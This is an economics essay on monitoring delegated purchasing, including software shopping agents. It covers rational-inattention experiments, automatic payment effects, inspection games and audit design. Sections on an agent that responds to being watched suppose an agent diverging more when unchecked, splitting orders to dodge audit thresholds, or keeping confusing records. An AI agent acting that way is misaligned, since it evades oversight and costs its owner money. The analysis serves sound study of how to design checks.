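The owner can decide how closely to look at each category separately because she can buy as much attention as she likes at the going price. If her total attention were fixed, as in Sims's original version, adding a category with expensive mistakes would leave less attention for the others. Jordi Mondria's *Portfolio Choice, Attention Allocation, and Price Comovement* (2010) studies a similar problem, in which investors divide their attention among assets.

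### Inattentive employers and inattentive agents

In the purchase model the agent is just a source of orders, some of them bad. Economists have also included the cost of information in models where someone has to pay, motivate or select the agent.

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, study an employer who turns raw performance data into ratings and bases pay on them. Their motivating example is a call centre, where software can convert recorded conversations into grades such as "satisfactory". More informative ratings cost more to produce, but cruder ones motivate less well, so the employer has to offer more in wages to get the same effort. The best ratings for a single worker use simple cutoffs, with more grades when processing is cheaper. When processing becomes more expensive, employers should rate the group instead of individuals.

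Their most relevant result for purchases is that an employer whose workers have several tasks should spend more on assessing the tasks they are more inclined to shirk. The comparison of cartridges and stationery considered only the frequency and cost of mistakes, and this result adds the worker's inclination to shirk. If the company behind a shopping agent earns fees from certain merchants, the choice of merchant deserves a closer check than the invoice arithmetic. Li and Yang also rule out deliberately adding randomness to ratings, because it could lead to appeals and lawsuits. An owner approving orders does not face that constraint, and her judgement in the purchase model is noisy by design.

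In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) simulated a manager who pays for attention and workers who respond. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, because such problems soon become too hard to solve on paper. In a one-period version, costly attention led to simpler pay schemes that earned the manager less and left the workers better off. With several workers and many periods, inattention to output narrowed the pay gap between more and less able workers, while inattention to effort left workers trying harder for practically no extra pay. The workers were simulated, but the results are a reason to doubt that an owner's inattention always benefits the agent.

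The model also lets the effort of getting information vary by source. Its example is a used car, whose price is easier to see than its condition. A firm's purchase is similar, because the screen shows the total but not whether the item works with the firm's printer.

The agent may be the one who economises on attention. An older literature on "delegated expertise" studies agents hired to find things out. According to Ilinov and colleagues, Lindbeck and Weibull (2020) extended its analysis of contracts to agents who can learn anything at an entropy cost. Ilinov and colleagues ask whom to hire when pay cannot depend on what the agent learns. In their opening example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right choice is worth 1 to each of them, and the minister can find out which policy is right at a personal cost. A candidate who is 90 percent sure gains at most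 0.1 from finding out, while one who is evenly split gains 0.5. The president does best to appoint the evenly split candidate, who is the most likely to investigate.

In the full model, where the agent can learn a little or a lot, an undecided agent also has a drawback, because the agent's starting beliefs influence the final decision. The best agent for the president leans the same way as the president but less strongly. By the same reasoning, a firm that is nearly certain its usual supplier is the cheapest might want a buyer who is only fairly confident of it. Some disagreement between owner and agent can then reduce the number of bad purchases, an effect that the divergence rate p does not measure on its own.

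### Counting red balls

Laboratory tests of the theory need a task in which the experimenter knows the truth and the subject can learn it with effort. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students in New York a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their choices matched the number of red ones. The students were under no time pressure, so they could be right every time by counting, but very few did. The rest gave up some accuracy to save effort, as the theory supposes.

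Dean and Neligh tested whether people adjust their attention or see the world through a fixed amount of noise. They showed students a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls. Students could take a sure 50 points, each giving a one percent chance of a prize, or a second option worth slightly less than that with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51. The difference was so small that looking was hardly worthwhile. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which gave 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. With fixed noise, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. But the third option made it worth finding out the number, and students who found that it was 51 then chose the second option. When there were 51 red balls, students chose the second option 55.6 percent of the time, up from 28.3 percent before the third was added. Matějka and McKay had predicted this kind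 of spillover.

The model has an odd practical implication for approval screens. Adding an "approve and reorder every month" button to a screen that offers only "approve" and "query" might get an owner to look at orders she used to approve without looking, and so catch some of the bad ones. She has more reason to look because the new option saves a lot of money if the order is right and wastes a lot if it is wrong.

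A second experiment, with 52 students, varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 points to 95. Accuracy rose from 67 to 75 percent, and 81 percent of the students behaved in a way that some cost of attention could explain. The rise is evidence against a fixed capacity for information, under which people could not learn more when the reward was higher.

But accuracy rose far more slowly with rewards than the entropy formula predicts. According to the formula, someone who is right 67 percent of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99.99 percent of the time for 95. Someone who is right only 75 percent of the time for 95 points should be right 51 percent of the time for 5, barely better than guessing. Averaging over people with different costs of attention exaggerates the gap, but it also appears in individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons of individual students' accuracy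 at two reward levels, and found that accuracy responded significantly too little in 66 and too much in 8. Caplin and Dean had found the same with cash prizes of $2 to $30. Allowing for students' dislike of risk reduced the number who responded too little, but some still did.

The owner's calculations depend on this part of the model. If a mistaken laptop order loses $400, the formula for a implies that fewer than one approved order in a hundred quadrillion would be wrong. But in the experiment, multiplying the reward by nineteen removed only a quarter of the errors. Real owners probably miss more of the expensive mistakes than the model predicts, and check stationery more closely than is optimal under the model.

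### When the likely answer is already known

As an agent improves, its orders become less likely to be bad. Dean and Neligh's third experiment is the closest to this situation. They told 54 students how likely each of two screens was, starting at even odds and then raising the probability of one screen to 60, 75 and 85 percent. From each student's accuracy at even odds, the model predicts how likely one screen must be before the student should stop looking and always pick it.

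About 30 percent of the students who should have stopped looking did so, compared with between 0 and 13 percent of those who should have kept looking, depending on the odds. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but most of those who should have stopped still chose the less likely answer some of the time. Dean and Neligh regard the success rate as a minimum, since a student who happened to get an easy screen might reasonably have looked. The prediction that a and b would stay the same was more accurate. Among students who should still have been looking, beliefs after choosing shifted significantly in only one of six comparisons.

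An owner who behaved like these students would start checking less at about the right time but would stop more gradually than the model predicts. This may not carry over to purchases, because the rarer screen never had a probability below 15 percent. If an agent made mistakes on 1 percent of orders, the owner might look through a hundred before finding anything wrong.

People's reports of supervising AI agents are consistent with the direction of the result. Repeated success made further checking seem less valuable to participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. One started verifying again after an AI cited a nonexistent article.

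### Mistakes that look right

The entropy formula also assumes that all mistakes with the same payoff are equally easy to spot, a weakness that would matter for purchases even if people responded perfectly to rewards. In the fourth experiment, 23 students judged whether a screen had more or fewer red balls than a cutoff of about 50, with the same $10 at stake each time. Each additional ball away from 50 raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, whereas the formula predicts that they would be as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60.

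Caplin and Dean's results support the same conclusion. The price of information that best fitted their data was 8.7 when students had to tell 47 red balls from 53, and 22.2 when they had to tell 49 from 51. In both tasks, the students' initial uncertainty was equal to that of a fair coin toss.

For the small firm, buying a cartridge for the next printer model in the range corresponds to the 51-ball screen, and buying a crate of dog food corresponds to the 60-ball screen. Each mistake wastes $40, but the owner will nearly always catch the dog food. If an agent improves by eliminating its obvious mistakes, p could therefore fall while λ rises, and the higher λ would raise the ceiling on undetected divergence.

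### Other ways to price attention

Both failures count against this particular formula for the cost of information, but not against rational inattention in general, which requires only that people weigh some such cost against the benefit. Dean and Neligh (2023) kept to that conclusion in the published version of their study, where the best-fitting formula allowed a more flexible response to incentives and made some truths harder to tell apart than others.

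To handle the cartridges and the dog food, they used a proposal by Hébert and Woodford, which groups similar possibilities into "neighbourhoods" and counts separately the effort of telling apart the members of each. This greatly improved the fit in the fourth experiment but could not help in the second, which had only two possibilities to distinguish.

Dean and Neligh tried two changes to slow the response to incentives. The first keeps the structure of the entropy cost but replaces entropy with a different measure of uncertainty. Costs of this kind are called *posterior-separable*, and *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022) describes several classes of them. They suit someone who keeps reading until sure enough, because Morris and Strack showed that the cost of waiting for evidence takes this form, as *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) explains. The second change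 keeps entropy but raises the amount of information to a power, so that each further unit costs more than the one before. The best-fitting power in the second experiment was 4.23.

Both changes fitted that experiment about equally well, and far better than the original, but they have different implications for what happens as the agent improves. Posterior-separable costs preserve the invariance of a and b. The numbers change, but undetected divergence still rises to a ceiling as the agent improves and then falls. With the power cost, the invariance fails. An owner who is learning little about an order can learn slightly more with almost no effort, so she never stops looking entirely, and her approvals become more accurate as the agent improves.

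If we apply the power of 4.23 to each of the small firm's orders and set the scale to match the entropy model for a 5 percent agent, undetected divergence is about 8 per thousand at a divergence rate of 10 percent, 5 at 5 percent, and less than 1 at 2 percent. The undetected rate falls throughout as the divergence rate falls, whereas in the entropy model it rises at some point. The ball-counting data can hardly distinguish the two models.

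The third experiment tested the invariance directly, but its results are mixed and do not decide between them. Average beliefs were roughly invariant, yet the power cost best described 43 percent of individual students, more than any other cost did. It would also be rash to apply a power estimated from even odds to a 2 percent agent. According to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), most research has concentrated on posterior-separable costs, with a smaller but growing literature on alternatives.

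All these cost functions assume that people know their own cost of attention. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested this by asking people what they would pay to make an attention-demanding task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own attention correctly, and experience did not reliably correct the error. Owners may similarly undervalue a clearer approval screen for their most expensive purchases.

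Skill seems to help people judge how long to think. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the harm from having less time later in the game. Strong players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players with less time also strayed further from the balance, which suggests that an owner who approves orders between meetings may misjudge how long to spend on each one.

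## What happens to attention when payment becomes automatic

In the models so far, checking a purchase always takes the owner extra effort. Someone who pays by hand learns the amount without that extra effort, because it is hard to count out cash or type in an amount without noticing how much it is. Automatic payment removes the counting and typing, so the owner learns what she paid only if she sets out to check.

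Suppose the small firm's owner pays for each order by hand, which takes 50 cents' worth of her time, and she can spot one in four divergent orders from the amount alone. With the agent that diverges on 2 percent of orders, she catches five divergent orders per thousand and misses 15. Her time and the divergent orders she misses together cost $1,100. If she switches to automatic payment, she misses all 20, but the total cost falls to $800. The firm saves $300, even though undetected divergence rises by a third with no change in the agent.

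If it cost her 10 cents an order to read the amounts on a screen before the money leaves, she could catch the same five mistakes and lower the total further, to $700. At 30 cents an order, the reading would cost more than it saved. But nothing now makes her read the amounts, so an owner can be right to automate her payments and still lose money by not replacing the check she made when she paid by hand.

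The idea that governments grow when taxes are hard to see goes back at least to John Stuart Mill in 1848. Milton Friedman later regretted helping to introduce income tax withholding in the United States during the Second World War, because it made the tax less visible. Good evidence was scarce because most studies simply compared places with more and less visible taxes, but toll roads offered a better test.

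### Electronic tolls

An electronic tag charges a driver's tolls to an account, so the driver delegates the payment but still decides whether to drive. In *E-ZTAX* (2009), Finkelstein first checked whether drivers with tags knew what they were paying. She surveyed 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show and asked what toll they had paid that day. Among tag users, 62 percent said they didn't know, compared with 2 percent of cash payers. When pressed to guess, 85 percent of tag users were wrong, compared with 31 percent of cash payers. Regular commuters did little better. In a telephone survey of people who often crossed the Hudson from New Jersey, 83 percent of the tag users who offered a figure were wrong, compared with 40 percent of the cash payers.

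Massachusetts drivers with electronic toll tags who guessed their toll wrong guessed $1.33 too high on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. They had lost track of what they were paying, which would make a toll increase harder to notice.

Finkelstein then collected toll histories for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, 87 of which had gone electronic by 2005. Tolls normally rose 2 percent a year, and electronic collection added about 1.5 percentage points to that once a facility adopted it. Electronic payment leveled off at about 60 percent of tolls after around 14 years, and by then tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than they would have been with cash alone. New construction did not explain the increase, and neither traffic nor revenue had followed an unusual pattern before electronic collection began.

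Toll authorities gained from higher tolls because hardly anyone drove less. Before electronic collection, a 10 percent rise in the toll cut traffic by only about 0.6 percent, and even that response weakened as tags spread. Politicians seem to have gained as well. Authorities had tended to avoid raising tolls in election years, but they became less reluctant after adopting electronic collection. Drivers who kept paying cash also lost, since their tolls rose too.

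For a toll of about a dollar, the increase comes to 20 to 40 cents a trip, or $100 to $200 a year for someone who makes 500 trips. Saving that much would be worth a few minutes' attention, but a driver could not lower the toll by watching it closely. She could only find another route or vote against an official, which puts her in the position of Downs's voter. Each driver's inattention was reasonable, but when most drivers stopped watching, they lost a check on the toll. Whether they were worse off overall depends on what the authorities did with the money and how much drivers valued not stopping to pay.

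### Electricity and water bills

Electricity customers can respond to a high bill by using less. In *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, Sexton (2015) used billing records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. He compared customers' electricity use before and after they signed up for automatic payment with that of customers who didn't sign up. Households used 4.0 percent more electricity after signing up, and businesses used as much as 8.1 percent more, even though businesses keep accounts. Low-income customers used 6.7 percent more after joining a scheme that spread seasonal costs evenly over the year. They still got bills, but the amount no longer followed that month's use.

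Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) reports data from more than 14 million monthly household records. Santee Cooper sold more power, and the extra use cost its residential customers an estimated $1.6 million in 2010.

They got electricity for that money, so they lost less than they overspent. Suppose a household with a $100 monthly bill uses 4 percent more power because it behaves as if the price were a tenth lower than it is. The value of each extra unit falls from about its full price to 90 percent of it, so the household gets $3.80 of comfort for its extra $4 and loses 20 cents a month. If the household had to misjudge the price by 40 percent to use that much more, it would lose 80 cents. Two minutes spent reading the bill would also cost 80 cents, at the 40 cents a minute used earlier for the owner's time. The loss would approach the full $4 only if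 the extra power was wasted, say on cooling an empty house.

Such comparisons could mislead because people may sign up for automatic payment just as their income rises, and use more for that reason. Lott (2017), in *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation*, examined this with about 150,000 household accounts at the water utility in Reno, Nevada. Automatic payment raised water use by 2 to 3 percent. The increase was much the same in cheap and expensive homes, which counts against the income explanation. Customers who later left automatic payment reduced their water use, but by less than it had risen.

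The Reno utility also let people switch to paperless bills without switching to automatic payment. Those customers still had to look up the bill to pay it. Once Lott controlled for automatic payment, going paperless made no clear difference to water use. The need to pay therefore seems to keep people informed more than the paper bill does.

The average water bill was about $38, so the increase was roughly a dollar a month, and again the household got more water for the money. Few people would write a cheque every month to save a dollar. But the utility had also used the bill to reach customers about other things. When it asked for voluntary cuts during a drought, customers on automatic payment used 6 percent more water than the others. Lott suggests that they had stopped noticing the utility's appeals as well as its prices.

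Even when people see their bills, the effect is modest. Using hourly smart meter readings, Gilbert and Graff Zivin found that household consumption fell by 0.6 to 1 percent after a bill arrived.

### Subscriptions and replacement cards

A subscription delegates a little more than automatic bill payment does, because it repeats the purchase as well as the payment. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, use card replacements to observe what happens when subscribers have to think about the purchase again. When a payment card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the subscription, which in an ordinary month continues without any action.

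One study followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large US services, using records from a payment card network. Around the time a subscriber's card was replaced, the share of the original subscribers still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully on the new cards, so people had not simply moved their spending to a different card.

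To work out what this was worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues fitted a model in which a subscriber's enjoyment of the service drifts up and down. She cancels once it falls below the price, provided she is paying attention that month. On average across the services, she had an 18 percent chance of paying attention in any given month, and sellers earned 87 percent more than they would have from fully attentive subscribers. The services differed enormously, as four of them show:

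| Service | Chance of attention each month | Months paid | Months paid with full attention | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| A | 11% | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| I | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |

(The months are averages for people who would cancel at some point if they paid full attention. About a quarter of service I's subscribers never would, which holds down its extra revenue.)

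The card data cannot show whether people keep subscriptions because they forget about them or because cancelling is too much trouble. A second model, in which everyone is attentive but cancelling takes effort, fits the data nearly as well and gives an estimate of 120 percent for the extra revenue. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably has the larger effect. They cite a survey in which almost 90 percent of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

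As with electricity, revenue is not the same as loss. A subscriber who pays $10 for a service now worth $8 to her loses $2 a month. But the charge repeats, so a small loss can build up in a way that a single wrong cartridge cannot. This changes the calculation of how often to look. Let q be the chance each month that a subscription stops being worth having, c the monthly loss once it has, and k the cost of a look. If the owner looks every T months, a subscription that goes bad runs on for T/2 months on average. Her monthly cost is therefore

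k/T + qcT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k/(qc))

If a check costs a payer $1, and a payment has a 2 percent chance each month of going bad and then losing her $10 a month, she should check about every three months. Checks and expected losses would then cost her 63 cents a month. With an 18 percent chance of checking in any given month, she checks about every five and a half months on average. Checking at regular intervals of that length would cost her 73 cents a month, only 10 cents more than the minimum.

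In the subscription model, people check their subscriptions at random times. Some gaps between checks are very long, so a bad subscription runs for about five and a half months on average, twice as long as with regular checks. This raises a subscriber's cost to about $1.28 a month. A reminder that spaced the same number of checks evenly would save her 55 cents a month. Requiring people to renew has a similar effect. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring active renewal every six months would cut sellers' extra revenue from inattention by 45 percent.

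### A sensible choice or a mistake

An owner who turns on automatic payment has chosen to stop writing cheques, but she may not have chosen to stop keeping track of what she spends. If she has chosen both, she may be quite happy to accept the overspending in exchange for the convenience. If she didn't consider the loss of tracking, or misjudged its effect, she is making a mistake that rational inattention does not allow for.

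Bronchetti and colleagues, who found that people undervalue help with an attention-demanding task, also tested reminders. They promised 2,306 people a reward for completing a survey later, varied the reward and the wait, and asked what each person would pay for reminders. If, for example, reminders raise the chance of completing the survey from 50 to 80 percent, each extra dollar of reward should make them worth about 30 cents more. This is true however much effort remembering takes, so the experimenters did not need to know that amount.

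Again, people's offers rose too little. In 2020 the researchers put the undervaluation at 59 percent, so in this example an extra dollar of reward would raise the offer by only about 12 cents. They found a similar shortfall in a field experiment with 1,373 users of an online education platform, where the help was a tool for planning when to do the coursework.

However, Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people must have foreseen that they would forget to cancel. Also, only about 2 percent of the Reno accounts ever left either automatic payment or paperless billing. That is weak evidence of contentment, because people who no longer see their bills have little reason to reconsider.

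In the card records, subscribers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive than the rest, and inertia raised sellers' revenue from them by more. If convenience fully explained inattention, the least attentive subscribers should instead be those whose time is worth most. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the subscription study, concludes that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He calls this bad but says it is unclear how bad, because that depends on why they don't cancel.

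Convenience explains the utility bills well enough, since a household probably loses less than a dollar a month on them, but it is a poor explanation for service B, whose subscribers paid for 14 months of something they would have kept for four. Checking once or twice a year would have been worth the small effort, unless the service was worth almost its price to them or was very hard to cancel.

### When the agent also chooses

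The people in these studies all made the first choice of what to buy themselves. Drivers chose their routes, households ran their own taps and air conditioners, and subscribers had once wanted what they signed up for. Sexton measured how much more people used, Finkelstein how much more they were charged, and Einav and colleagues how much longer they went on paying. These percentages therefore can't be used as estimates of a divergence rate or of undetected purchases per thousand.

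People also take in information without extra effort when they choose a product. Someone picking a cartridge from a catalogue, for example, reads the model number along the way. An owner who leaves the choice to an agent misses this information as well as what she would have noticed when paying. Delegating to an agent could therefore have a larger effect than automating tolls or bills did. But a software agent, unlike a toll tag, can read bills, so an owner could ask it to tell her when a price goes up or to list the subscriptions she hasn't used since spring.

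Sexton proposed requiring customers to take one small action each month, such as opening an email, before a payment went through. The approval step that OpenAI and Meta now require is similar. Once that step is removed, owners will no longer have to tap to approve a payment, but they will also lose an occasion to look at the total. A statement sent afterwards may not replace that look. Finkelstein found no sign that tolls rose more slowly where the authority sent drivers unrequested monthly statements, although her data could not rule out a fairly large difference.

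Any effect may also take a long time to appear. In Reno, the rise in water use became clear only about four years after people signed up for automatic payment. If owners stop watching their agents that gradually, data from the first months of spending through Dots and Muse will overstate how attentive owners will be later.

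## Monitoring an agent that responds to being watched

Toll authorities raised their charges once drivers had stopped noticing them. The small firm's agent, by contrast, has so far made bad purchases at a rate that does not depend on how often anyone checks. But a clerk who accepts gifts from a supplier has a reason to behave worse when nobody is looking, and so does a company that earns fees from the shops its software chooses. Checking such agents works partly by deterring bad purchases.

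### The inspection game

Suppose the agent gains g from a divergent purchase that goes unnoticed and loses f if the owner catches it. As before, the owner pays k to inspect an order and loses L on each divergent one she misses. Each side acts without knowing what the other will do. If she inspected every order, the agent would never diverge and the inspections would find nothing. If she then stopped inspecting, the agent would diverge every time. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares this to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive the way the ball goes and the kicker wants to send it the other way, so both need to be unpredictable.

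The game settles only where neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If the owner inspects a share m of orders at random, a divergent purchase is worth

(1 − m)g − mf

to the agent on average, and an honest one is worth nothing. The agent will mix the two only if they pay equally well, which requires

m = g/(g + f)

The owner will inspect some orders and not others only if an inspection saves, on average, exactly what it costs. That requires pL = k, or

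p = k/L

This is the checking threshold again. A passive agent can diverge more or less often than the threshold, but an agent that responds to monitoring ends up diverging at exactly that rate, because the owner would inspect everything if it diverged more often and nothing if it diverged less often.

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs, so, oddly, reducing the agent's temptation leaves more divergence undetected. For the small firm, k is $1 and L is $40, so 25 orders in every thousand are divergent. If f and g are both $10, the owner inspects half the orders and misses 12.5 divergent ones per thousand. If g falls to $2, the agent diverges as often as before, but the owner inspects only a sixth of the orders and misses 20.8. A heavier penalty has the same effect. With g at $10, raising f from $10 to $90 cuts inspections to a tenth of orders and raises undetected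 divergence to 22.5 per thousand. To reduce divergence itself, the firm needs cheaper inspections. If each inspection cost 50 cents, the agent would diverge half as often.

The owner's total cost is $1,000 per thousand orders in every case but the last, where it is $500. She spends less on inspections when the agent is less tempted, but the purchases she misses cost her as much as she saves.

Reducing an agent's honest mistakes can increase its deliberate ones. Suppose the agent sometimes errs by accident, and the firm penalises only deliberate divergence. The owner's decision depends on the total rate of bad orders, so the total stays at 2.5 percent. If a better tool cuts honest mistakes from 2 percent of orders to 1 percent, deliberate ones rise from about 0.5 percent to 1.5 percent. In the earlier models, a more competent agent lowered the owner's cost or left it the same. Here the cost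 stays the same, and the agent uses the owner's extra trust to take more for itself.

### Committing to an audit rate

These results depend on the owner deciding each time whether an inspection is worth it. If she instead announces an audit rate just above g/(g + f) and keeps to it, the agent loses money on average by diverging, so it stops diverging.

| | Orders audited | Divergent per thousand | Undetected per thousand | Owner's cost per thousand |
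|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, g = $10 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | $1,000 |
| No commitment, g = $2 | 17% | 25 | 20.8 | $1,000 |
| Commitment, g = $10 | Just over 50% | 0 | 0 | About $500 |
| Commitment, g = $2 | Just over 17% | 0 | 0 | About $167 |

When the owner commits to an audit rate, a less tempted agent saves the owner money, and undetected divergence does not rise because there is none. The audit rate is nearly the same in the first and third rows, but in the third the agent knows that the owner will not cut back on audits.

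Keeping the promise is hard because the audits never find anything. An owner who looked at a year of clean results and applied the rule for a passive agent would stop auditing, and an agent who expected her to stop would start diverging. She can make stopping difficult by writing the audit rate into a contract, or by having a computer pick orders at random and hold the payment until someone has looked. (Audits also tell her how reliable the agent is, which gives her another reason to continue.)

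Commitment also makes heavy penalties look attractive. If f were $990 and g $10, the firm could audit one order in a hundred, and with a still larger penalty it could audit one in a million. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues found the same problem with rewards in *Clause for Concern*. An owner can promise a bonus to an agent whose work passes a random inspection, then save money each time by making the bonus larger and the inspections rarer. No best contract exists, because the owner can always find a cheaper one. They show that a best contract does exist if an agent who passes inspection can never earn more than one who escapes it. In practice, an agent can lose only what it has, and a careless audit might impose an enormous penalty on an honest agent.

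An owner may also need to commit to being lenient. *Better Monitoring . . .Worse Productivity?* (Zhu 2018) studies an employer who privately sees evidence about a worker's effort and can dismiss the worker because of it. One warning sign might appear for 10 percent of lazy workers and 0.1 percent of diligent ones, and another for 60 percent and 40 percent. The second sign separates the groups by more percentage points, so attaching a given penalty to it produces more effort, but it also punishes many diligent workers. An employer who wants as much effort as possible today will use both signs. Both sides foresee this and agree at the start on a contract that makes dismissal rare or impossible, which leaves the worker little reason to try. Adding poor evidence to a good monitoring system can therefore reduce effort to zero.

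### How people play the game

Few people would work out an equilibrium by considering someone else's payoffs. To see what they do instead, Rauhut and Junker brought 196 people into a laboratory in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief. Each theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

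In equilibrium, the heavier punishment should have cut inspections from 83 percent to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. Inspections fell by much less than that, and theft fell too. Under the light punishment, inspectors checked less and thieves stole more than predicted, and the reverse held under the heavy one. Half the sessions presented the punishments in the opposite order, so order did not explain the difference.

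Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, instead changed the inspectors' rewards in an experiment with 200 people. In equilibrium, a larger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft without changing how often inspectors inspect. In the experiment, theft fell, but inspections became more frequent.

People in both experiments responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's, whereas the theory predicts that they respond only to the other side's. Only the ratio of g to f matters in the formula for m, so reducing the agent's temptation is similar to increasing the punishment. With less temptation, a human agent would probably diverge less often, and the owner would not relax monitoring as far as a sixth. The rise from 12.5 to 20.8 undetected purchases is therefore an upper estimate of the harm to the small firm, and there may be no rise at all.

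Rewards can also replace some of the punishment. In a laboratory game between employers and workers, rewards and sanctions were equally effective against shirking when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers with access to both mainly used rewards.

### Which purchases to audit

A random audit ignores what the owner often learns about an order without checking it, such as its price or whether anyone complained. In models of *costly state verification*, one side knows the truth and the other can pay to find it out. Fallah and Jordan (2024), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, trace the idea to work on debt by Townsend in 1979 and by Gale and Hellwig in 1985. A lender cannot see how much a borrower has earned but can pay to examine the books. Under a simple loan, the borrower owes a fixed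 sum, and the lender examines the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who pays in full gains nothing by lying about earnings, so the lender need not check. The small firm could likewise pay a contractor a flat $50 for each routine delivery and ask for receipts only when the contractor wants more.

*Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* reaches a similar rule for an owner who sees the results of an agent's work but not the effort behind them. In a variety of settings, she should investigate if and only if the result falls below some critical level, a policy known as *lower-tailed* auditing. A poor result could come from bad luck or from slack, and an investigation can help her tell which. She does not need to choose audits at random, because the agent does not know in advance exactly how the work will turn out.

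A purchasing agent who knows that the firm audits every order above $200 can split a $300 order into two $150 orders to avoid an audit. A fixed rule deters an agent only if the agent cannot control the figure that triggers the audit, so the firm would still need to audit some orders below $200 at random.

The owner must also decide how much evidence to collect. In *Optimal monitoring design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) model an owner who buys independent signals of the agent's effort one at a time, each at the same price. The cheapest way to secure a given level of effort is to keep buying signals until the evidence reaches either an upper or a lower threshold. The agent then receives one of two wages, which may be why many firms offer a single bonus that a worker either gets or doesn't. An owner reviewing a month of orders could likewise read them one at a time until she is convinced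 either way.

An owner can deter bad behaviour by paying for results alone if that behaviour affects the results often enough. Fallah and Jordan consider agents who can skip a safety measure and usually get away with it. Suppose an agent earns $50 for a job, unless visible harm follows, and can save $5 by skipping a precaution. If skipping it causes harm 2 percent of the time, the agent saves $5 but loses only $1 in pay on average. If an agent who fails an inspection also goes unpaid, the owner has to inspect about 8 percent of jobs at random to make skipping unprofitable. If harm were likely enough, the owner would not need to inspect at all. Rare harms therefore need more inspection than common ones, because the results seldom reveal that the agent skipped the precaution.

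Their model also implies that more temptation does not always call for more inspection. When the precaution becomes more expensive, the owner should raise the agent's pay, and may then need to inspect less because the agent has more to lose.

### Keeping divergence where nobody looks

The small firm checked its orders from new suppliers and for spare parts but left the 800 routine orders alone, because only five of them were bad. That plan fails if the agent responds to it. If the agent gains $2 from every unnoticed divergence on a routine order, it has a reason to diverge on all 800, which would cost the firm $32,000 a month. A $10 penalty would prevent this only if the firm audited a little over a sixth of the routine orders, at a cost of about $133. So unless the agent is passive, some checks belong wherever it could gain, however clean the record is, and not only where past mistakes were.

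An agent can also make itself hard to check. In a case study, Fallah and Jordan gave an owner a limited number of inspections to divide among agents who were identical except for the cost of inspecting them. The best plan included no inspections for many of the agents who were expensive to inspect. Agents could therefore benefit from keeping confusing records, even if they had nothing else to hide.

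Sellers have similar reasons to avoid attention, but they may have to keep their prices down to do so. *Competing for Consumer Inattention* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Rozen, 2014) models people who buy several products, each from a well-known seller or a less visible rival, whose identity and price they learn only by investigating. Each buyer has time to investigate a certain number of products and chooses those where the well-known seller charges most. A well-known seller can therefore make buyers less likely to investigate its product by keeping its price down.

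Let α be the share of buyers who never compare prices, and A the average share of products that buyers in general are able to investigate. If a product is worth V to everyone and costs nothing to make, the sellers' profits in the model imply an average price of

αV(1 + A)

If a product is worth $100, 20 percent of buyers never compare, and A is 70 percent, the average price is $34. If the other buyers become busier and A falls to 40 percent, the average price drops to $28, because well-known sellers compete harder to go unnoticed. But if the share who never compare also rises to 30 percent, the average price climbs to $42. An owner who checks a few purchases, chosen by price, gets some protection on the rest, while an owner who never checks gets none and makes other buyers worse off.

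The protection covers only what the owner can see without investigating, which in the model is the price. A seller could just as easily save money by lowering quality. Small overcharges can also persist. If an agent added 90 cents to every order, the firm would lose $900 on a thousand orders, but a $1 check on any one order would cost more than it recovered. The check would be worth its cost only if it also stopped the overcharging on later orders.

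### Audits of Indonesian roads

Whether audits deter real theft is hard to measure because thieves don't report what they steal. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A team elected by the village bought the materials and hired the workers. Normally a project had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them, after the grants were fixed but before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

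When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the difference between what the village said it had spent and the cost estimated from this information. Olken also built test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during honest construction.

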